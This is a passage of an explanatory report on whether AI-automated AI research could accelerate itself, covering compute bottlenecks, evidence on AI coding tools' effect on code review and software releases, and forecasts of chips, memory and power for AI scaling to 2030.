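Better algorithms affect later discoveries in two ways. They use up some of the easy ideas or open up new ones, and they make AI models more capable, which helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the second effect by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. Suppose 1% better algorithms make models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable models speed up discovery by 0.6%. The second effect is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the first effect is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress slows unless some outside input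 keeps growing.

Shortages of five inputs could weaken the loop. Human labour would limit discovery if AI could do only part of the research, for instance because it lacked the judgement to choose good problems. Experimental compute would limit it if automated researchers had more ideas than they could test, and inference compute (used to run trained models) would limit it if there weren't enough chips to run those researchers. A laboratory with plenty of new algorithms might still lack the training compute or the data to turn them into better models. Forethought replies that software progress need not depend on ever more data, because it already consists of getting the same capability from less compute and less data.

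The loop may also speed up for a while and then stall. If two parts of a training process use a lot of compute and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the other soon accounts for nearly all the compute used, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment as an early sign of such limits. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found their first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Each further 1% of speed from human contributors cost about $2,500, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what larger or better-organised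 groups of agents could do.

For the loop as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough calculation. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use a gain of 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute. Each ECI point must then raise total research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

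Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey, so they estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. Anthropic's employees later did report a twelvefold gain, but this doesn't show that the threshold was reached, because they were using a stronger model, for which the threshold would be higher too.

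The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends on which estimates are used. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year if one counts every stage of a model's development. That figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the same 9% would exceed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, as this suggests, each unit of input is yielding less and the threshold is higher than 15%.

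The 9% estimate also assumes that total research effort rises as much as people's productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge is too generous. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of frontier laboratories' research spending. If σ is exactly 1 and compute is fixed, only the remaining third of research input can grow, so the effective returns fall to a third of their original value. This adjustment brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of returns below 1, though most were above 1 before it. Applied to the Anthropic survey, the same adjustment turns a fourfold gain in labour into a 1.6-fold gain in effort, or about 3% per ECI point.

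So a fixed supply of compute can prevent an explosion even if it doesn't put a hard limit on research effort. A large one-off speed-up would still be possible, because when σ = 1, research effort can grow without limit as long as labour does.

### Automating more tasks and making them cheaper

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. The share matters because, under Amdahl's law, speeding up half the work can at most double the pace of research, while doing 90% of the work ten times faster makes research 5.3 times as fast.

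*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. Tadepalli objects that standard growth models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of inference compute.

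A software-only explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the same chips can run more automated researchers, but the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the laboratory must spread the same chips across them. For example, chips that can do the work of 1,000 researchers provide 100 researchers for each of ten tasks, but only ten for each of 100 tasks.

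Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which must be above 1:

Efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

Capability return = shrinkage of human-only work / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. To estimate the capability return, he combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. On those figures, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work each time the horizon doubles. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software, the only part that would continue without more chips, and arrives at a capability return of 3.45.

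Both conditions hold at these central values, though efficiency barely meets its condition. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the combinations, which he considers the more robust result. On the central estimates, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion, but the interval is too wide for a regulator to tell whether it had succeeded.

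The time-horizon tests probably make the capability return look too high. They mostly use tasks that a computer can mark, while research also involves choosing questions and interpreting ambiguous results. If AI improves more slowly at such work, the set of tasks that only humans can do will shrink more slowly than the test results imply.

Tadepalli calculates that knowing σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. At his central values, the capability return would be about 1.35 even if σ were 0. But his σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, while Whitfill and Wu's describes how easily thinking can replace experiments. His model omits experimental and training compute, so its results can't rule out the compute bottleneck.

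He leaves out two other things that could speed up progress. In his model, an AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as a more efficient worker at that task. Some tasks also always remain for humans in the model, so it can't describe what happens after full automation.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Estimates of software progress usually attribute any improvement in AI that growth in compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. That works only if the algorithms would have been as useful without the extra compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for the initial training of language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They retrained historical designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs.

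Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, according to Tadepalli's summary. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed 2,700-fold, leaving only about a 2.6-fold gain that was the same at every scale. They set out to test the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found that innovations can yield less together than their separate gains would suggest, and that the measured rate of progress depends on the older algorithm used for comparison.

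Much of the apparent progress in software may therefore have needed progress in hardware. If only the 2.6-fold gain counted, efficiency would have grown by about 9% a year, and Tadepalli's efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to roughly 0.1. This lower estimate is too pessimistic for a laboratory whose compute stops growing at today's frontier, because the laboratory could still use new algorithms that work well at that scale. The estimate is also based on training efficiency, while Tadepalli's model requires the efficiency of running AI models. Still, the estimated return depends heavily on whether past gains would have happened without growing compute.

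Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements most helpful to large models also take the most compute to find and validate. This fits Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, in which small experiments are poor substitutes for large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the pattern differently. Laboratories expected compute to keep growing, so they had reason to look for algorithms that would benefit from more of it. A laboratory with fixed compute would instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Rosenberg made the same argument earlier, that shortages redirect research. This explanation makes the historical pattern a weaker guide to a future without new chips, but nobody yet knows how much progress laboratories would make with such methods.

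### The case for cheaper experiments

Tom Davidson makes the fullest case against a strict compute limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. Sceptics often take their estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap AI research at about six times its present speed. Davidson thinks such estimates are weak evidence about AI because they mostly come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands or more.

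The usual estimates also cover short periods, before firms have had time to reorganise. Over the long run, labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily, with σ close to 1. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks instead of decades. They would also be more skilled as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee.

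He also argues that research needs experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. Researchers could get more from the same compute by using smaller models, stopping failing runs early, designing more informative experiments and optimising the code. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips.

In Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, however, better algorithms also make frontier models more capable, so an experiment has to be more ambitious to count as near the frontier. If research and frontier training both become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run the same number of frontier experiments as before. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the frontier.

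Davidson points to the past decade as evidence that AI research can speed up without more compute. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck argument. But the number of researchers rose over the same period, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that growing scale accounted for part of the measured progress. None of this shows how a laboratory would fare if its compute stopped growing.

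Davidson estimates that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably argue for a low maximum.

Within his range, he expects compute to matter little at first and much more later. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour raises effort 2.8 times at the bottom of the range and 3.2 times at the top. After a thousandfold increase, the top figure is three times the bottom one. Although he is fairly optimistic about substitution, he gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

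### An experiment that could measure σ

The most direct test would randomly assign research teams to receive more labour, more compute, both or neither. If extra labour achieves little alone but a lot together with extra compute, the two are complements. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well, using AI agents for the extra labour because human researchers are expensive. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

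Doubling the labour, however, would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, it raises effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect amid the noise of real research projects. Ten times the labour would multiply effort by 4.3 if σ is 2 and by 1.8 if σ is 0.5. A useful trial would therefore need to vary labour at least tenfold, and only AI agents could supply that much extra labour affordably. The trial would measure σ for those agents, with their particular weaknesses, and the estimate could change as they improved.

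The trial would also have to vary the size of the models the teams try to improve, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ in whether they tie the need for compute to the size of frontier models. Teams could develop improvements on small models, and the laboratory could then test them on models ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger. Small experiments would be good substitutes for large ones if the ranking of ideas stayed the same, but if ideas that won at a small scale often failed at a large one, extra researchers would still have to wait for large runs. Testing at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, as Ho and Whitfill point out, so only a few organisations could do it.

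## What limited output in firms once AI sped up coding

Software companies have already run a looser version of that experiment. Since 2022, AI tools have made code much faster to write, while people have still done most of the work of checking it, combining it and deciding what to build. Programmers leave detailed records of each step, so researchers can see how much faster coding increases the output of finished products.

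Early trials of AI coding tools had conflicting results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers who received a tool that suggests the next lines of code finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In a 2025 METR trial with more capable tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on software they knew well. Two studies from 2026 follow developers who adopted coding agents, the newest tools, which can write and test whole features.

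### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

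The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI's share of this increase is harder to measure because early adopters were already more productive than other developers. The estimate of AI's effect therefore comes from comparing each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool. Because developers started in different months, the comparison can also remove the effect of anything that touched everyone at once, such as a holiday or a company-wide push. At April 2026 levels of use, the estimated gain from AI is 1.46 times. Only about 12% came immediately, and the rest grew as developers used the tools more.

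The estimated effect depends on the method. Two other estimators, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds up over time. AI probably raised output at this company, but the doubling is not a reliable estimate of the gain.

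The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of this shows that the extra code was worth having. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the tool's cost per pull request increased more than tenfold.

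He and colleagues call their results an upper envelope, meaning that most companies should expect smaller gains. The company they studied was young and keen on AI, did not limit spending on AI tools, and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

### Who checked the extra code

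The company was also hiring, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people who reviewed them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Much of the remaining human review was approval without a comment. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

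The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the share that got a commented review fell from 39% to 21%, so the number of commented reviews rose roughly 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers. If the company had kept requiring comments on 39% of changes and reviewers had done the same amount of work, total output could have risen only 1.7-fold, and output per developer by about 13% instead of 109%. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because reviewers might have worked harder under such a rule. Still, much of the doubling in output per developer seems to have depended on the company accepting less human checking.

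Human review itself did not get faster. Among pull requests that got a commented review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging before the surge, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because more of the work skipped this kind of review.

It is still unclear whether the company removed a needless constraint or only postponed problems. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to understand in a few years, and most of the extra code was only a few months old when the study ended.

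Human checking is also limited in public software projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI got no comment or review from anyone except the contributor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found that people reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users accounted for it.

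Findings also differ on whether AI-written code moves through review more slowly. At the company He and colleagues studied, it took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average. The results may differ because He and colleagues compared work by the same author in the same month and adjusted for its size, whereas a simple average is also affected by the easier jobs people may give agents.

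### From code to releases

A merged change is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, from individual lines to published releases. They identified AI users from Microsoft's internal records and from traces that AI tools leave in public projects, such as a configuration file for Claude Code.

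The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers from the same year may have been using AI privately. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the matched developer had to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding date. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation had passed.

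| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues checked their method by applying it to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, raised them by 23%. Even if the whole Docker effect came from people adopting tools at busy times, most of the 109% increase for supervised agents would remain.

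The widely quoted contrast between 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases needs some care because both figures are sums of separate estimates for different groups of developers, including people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025. The 180% also includes work by autonomous agents, which can't publish releases and so add nothing to the 30%. The comparison is cleaner for supervised agents alone, which led to 109% more commits and 20% more releases, but that release figure covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI.

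Releases also vary in size. A team that publishes an update on the first of each month makes twelve releases a year, however much goes into each one. Some of the missing output may therefore be in larger releases, but the study doesn't measure their size.

### How much more code alone could achieve

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of production stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

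(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%, σ is how easily that input replaces human effort, and ρ depends on σ as before. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Repeating the calculation for the remaining stages gives a predicted 9.1% increase in releases, compared with a measured 10%.

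With an unlimited supply of code, the same calculation gives 9.4%. In this model, autocomplete had already provided nearly all the gain possible from faster typing, so any further gain had to come from the later stages.

Agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer or preparing whole pull requests. The model, which was fitted to autocomplete data, underpredicts agents' effect on files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. The 9.4% ceiling therefore applies to tools that only write code, and it rises when AI takes over work closer to the release.

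The estimate of σ is only suggestive, because the model assumes that θ and σ are the same at every stage and that people don't move their time from writing to reviewing. The estimate also depends heavily on the steep drop from lines of code to files. If autocomplete led people to write longer code for the same job, that drop would exaggerate the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers chose whether to accept each suggestion. This weakens the objection, but a developer can easily accept wordy code.

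The two studies also differ on why the gains grow. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice. In the study by He and colleagues, output rises with accumulated use, but the researchers can't separate this from the effect of better models. A made-up release date they tested, in August 2025, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A company that adopts late can catch up quickly if better models drive the gains, but will need months if practice matters more.

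### More apps without more use

More releases are useful only if people want the software. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google's store recovered modestly from a long decline, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration in new products.

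In the three marketplaces with a clear measure of use, each month's new products drew no more total ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier months' releases had. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports Demirer's view that companies still use workflows designed before AI and should move people to later stages, such as releasing and maintaining products. Moving people would help if the new apps are unfinished or poorly tested. But if the limit is how much time people have to try new apps, better testing would mostly shift users between apps.

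Demirer and colleagues go too far when they also rule out the possibility that people are finding apps that suit them better. They cite the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months, which rose from about 79% to 86%. The share with at least ten ratings therefore fell from about 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps grew by half, as many apps as before would still have reached ten. Growth was at least that large by the spring of 2026, so the number of modestly successful apps may have held steady or even risen, though total use did not.

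### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's figures for its own staff show a similar gap, though the evidence is weaker. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the company concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

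The share of code that AI writes depends on what one counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an earlier claim of 90%. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the share of merged lines at more like 50%. Redwood thought the figure would be closer to 90% if it included scripts that people run once and throw away.

Research at Anthropic has sped up much less than its code output. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August risk report, AI has made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On GitHub, supervised agents multiplied lines of code by 8.4 but releases by only 1.2. Research progress and software releases are only loosely comparable, but both increased much less than the amount of code.

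Anthropic says human code review has become its constraint, the same obstacle that He and colleagues found. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. All these company figures are self-reported, and Anthropic sells the tool it is describing. The figure for research speed is somewhat more believable because it is less flattering to the product, although a company might also prefer a low estimate in a report about risk.

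### What firms say is stopping them

Most companies' main business isn't software, and many use little AI or none. When the US Census Bureau surveyed businesses in the winter of 2023–24, those not using AI most often said it didn't apply to their business. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks only firms that have considered AI but don't use it. They have most often cited a lack of expertise, and many also mention unclear legal consequences or worries about data protection.

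A firm that sees no use for AI has no reason to find out what the law says about it. Firms that have considered an AI project are much more likely to have met a legal question, so regulation will rank higher in a survey that asks only them, even if the rules are identical. The survey results therefore don't prove that regulation holds back European firms but not American ones.

Even a well-designed survey list of reasons for not using AI gives weak evidence of cause. The responses show how many firms name an obstacle, but not how much AI those firms would use without it. A firm that lacks both trained staff and legal clearance may tick both boxes, and solving only one of these problems would still leave it without AI. One obstacle may also be reported as another. A manager may say that AI doesn't apply to the business because the useful products are too expensive, or because a supplier has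 kept them off the market for legal reasons.

People can also misjudge effects on their own work, even though they know that work far better than a hypothetical change in the law. In METR's trial, AI slowed programmers down, but they estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

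## Forecasts of the chips, memory, power and money that AI scaling needs

Physical inputs are easier to measure than managers' reasons for not using AI. Turbine makers announce how much they plan to produce, chip companies report their sales, and satellite images show how far construction has progressed. Forecasters can therefore project how much computing AI developers will want in 2030, estimate how much of each input suppliers can deliver by then, and identify which input will run short first.

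The best-known forecast of this kind is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from 2024. It estimates how large a single training run could become, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

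### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

The power estimate shows how the method works. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). The run projected for 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of the Llama run, or 6 GW.

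Epoch AI estimated supply by starting from about 40 GW of US data-centre capacity of all kinds and assuming growth of 15% a year, which gives 90 GW in 2030. Websites and ordinary cloud computing would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might put about a quarter of that, or 8 GW, into one training run, which would be just enough to meet demand.

The table gives the study's results for every limit. An H100 equivalent is any mix of chips with the computing power of one H100, and a token is a word or part of a word. The latency limit exists because each training step has to finish before the next can start, so beyond a certain point extra chips can't shorten a run.

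| Limit | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 500–15,000 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 1,000–100,000 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 5,000–300,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 3,000–10 million |
| Latency | Current chips and networks | 150,000–5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably run short first, followed by chips. That order was only a best guess, because the ranges overlap and even in the narrowest ones the top figure is about 30 times the bottom one.

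The compute used in the largest training runs has kept growing about fourfold a year. The largest run that Epoch AI has identified is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier. Estimates of the power needed have risen slightly. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection from April 2025 of 9 GW for the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 10 GW for training a frontier model by the end of the decade.

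The forecast that the United States would have 30 GW for AI by 2030 was much too low. AI data centres worldwide had reached about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If half of that was in the United States, and capacity keeps doubling every year, the country will pass 30 GW around the end of 2026. The error probably came from the growth rate, which Epoch AI took from utilities' plans and analysts' forecasts. It acknowledged that this arguably made its figure conservative. Utilities plan for the customers they expect, so their plans are a poor guide to what they could supply to customers willing to pay far more.

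The limits set by data and latency still look distant. The lowest estimate of the data limit is about 120 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the lowest estimate of the latency limit is about 6,000 times. In its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged that growth in data, hardware, energy and investment could continue to the end of the decade.

The size of the largest training run has also become a less useful measure of progress. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power use is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users, so a limit on the largest run would leave most uses of compute unaffected. Developers could also spread a run across several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

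### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines parts from several factories. One factory makes the processors on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Another makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can feed data to a processor fast enough to keep it running. Advanced packaging then joins the two so closely that they work as one unit. In 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and HBM as the steps holding back the expansion of chip production.

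The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Google designs its AI chips, known as TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65% in one quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer ones are more powerful. At the third quarter's rate, Broadcom ships the equivalent of 8 million H100s a year. If that rate only doubled each year, it would reach 128 million by late 2030, more than the 100 million that Epoch AI's central estimate allowed for one training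 run. The chip forecast from 2024 therefore looks attainable, provided that memory and packaging keep up.

Memory is the most doubtful part of these forecasts. SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), expects the shortage to last through 2030. Its competitor Micron estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory, so a factory that switches to HBM makes less memory for phones and laptops. New factories take years to build. SK Hynix benefits when customers believe the shortage will last, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. Its forecast is still informative, since the company knows its own building plans, but a buyer would want to compare it with an independent one.

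A shortage can worsen even while supply grows rapidly. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the units in which companies sell language model use, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chip counts somewhat understate the growth in that capacity. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A laboratory can also increase its compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would go from using a quarter of the total to using all of it within about three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as total supply, whichever input was limiting it. Faster chip production would then matter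 more to them than it does now, when they can still outbid other users.

### Electricity and the equipment that delivers it

Estimates of data centres' current electricity use differ widely. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up from 270 in 2020, and an estimate of 788 from the Energy Institute and S&P Global. The IEA's 2025 figure is about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The higher estimate includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA's excludes, so the two are not directly comparable.

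AI needs much more power in a few places, including the US. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by 2030 if present trends continue. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Anthropic said in 2025 that the US AI sector was on track to need at least 50 GW by 2028.

He nevertheless thinks that US supply will probably keep up. American power generation has hardly grown for decades, but neither has demand, so the lack of growth doesn't prove that growth is hard. The grid also has spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build it for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year. It could supply another 76 GW if data centres reduced their load at those times enough to cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*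 presents the Duke University study behind this estimate as a challenge to the consensus that AI needs an expensive expansion of the power system. Ostrovsky points out that if flexible use were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

Spare generation is of little use if the power can't reach the site. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that this is America's real problem. The delay comes partly from permits and grid queues and partly from a shortage of equipment. Lead times for transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site, have risen from 24–30 months to four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute NYU DRI. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives a shorter wait of two to four years for large transformers, but says gas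 turbine deliveries are stretching towards seven years.

Turbine makers have been slow to expand because orders collapsed after the last boom. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, when American companies expected the internet to use enormous amounts of electricity. Both GE and its competitor Siemens later had years below 10 GW (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*). GE's successor, GE Vernova, now plans to reach 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories. Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 GW to more than 30 GW by 2028–30.

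Even a turbine maker willing to expand faster would depend on the four Western companies that make nearly all the blades, which have to survive extreme heat. These companies also supply the makers of jet engines. They are much smaller than their customers and would suffer most if they built new factories and AI demand then collapsed. Historians such as Rosenberg found that a shortage attracts the effort that ends it, but suppliers have to believe that demand will last long enough to pay for a new factory.

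Data-centre developers have responded by buying whatever generators they can get. Piston engines and small turbines need fewer exotic materials or less assembly than the large turbines that utilities prefer. At the end of 2025, buyers could get many of them within one to three years. Meta's on-site plant in New Albany, Ohio, uses several turbine models and gas engines, apparently because these could be delivered on time.

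SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on these projects, counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power generation for AI, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts that only about 3 GW of computing capacity will run on such power by the end of the year. It also reports that some buyers are reselling turbines from failed projects. The orders are good evidence of what companies are willing to pay for, but much weaker evidence of how much power they will have in 2028.

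### What expensive power adds to the bill

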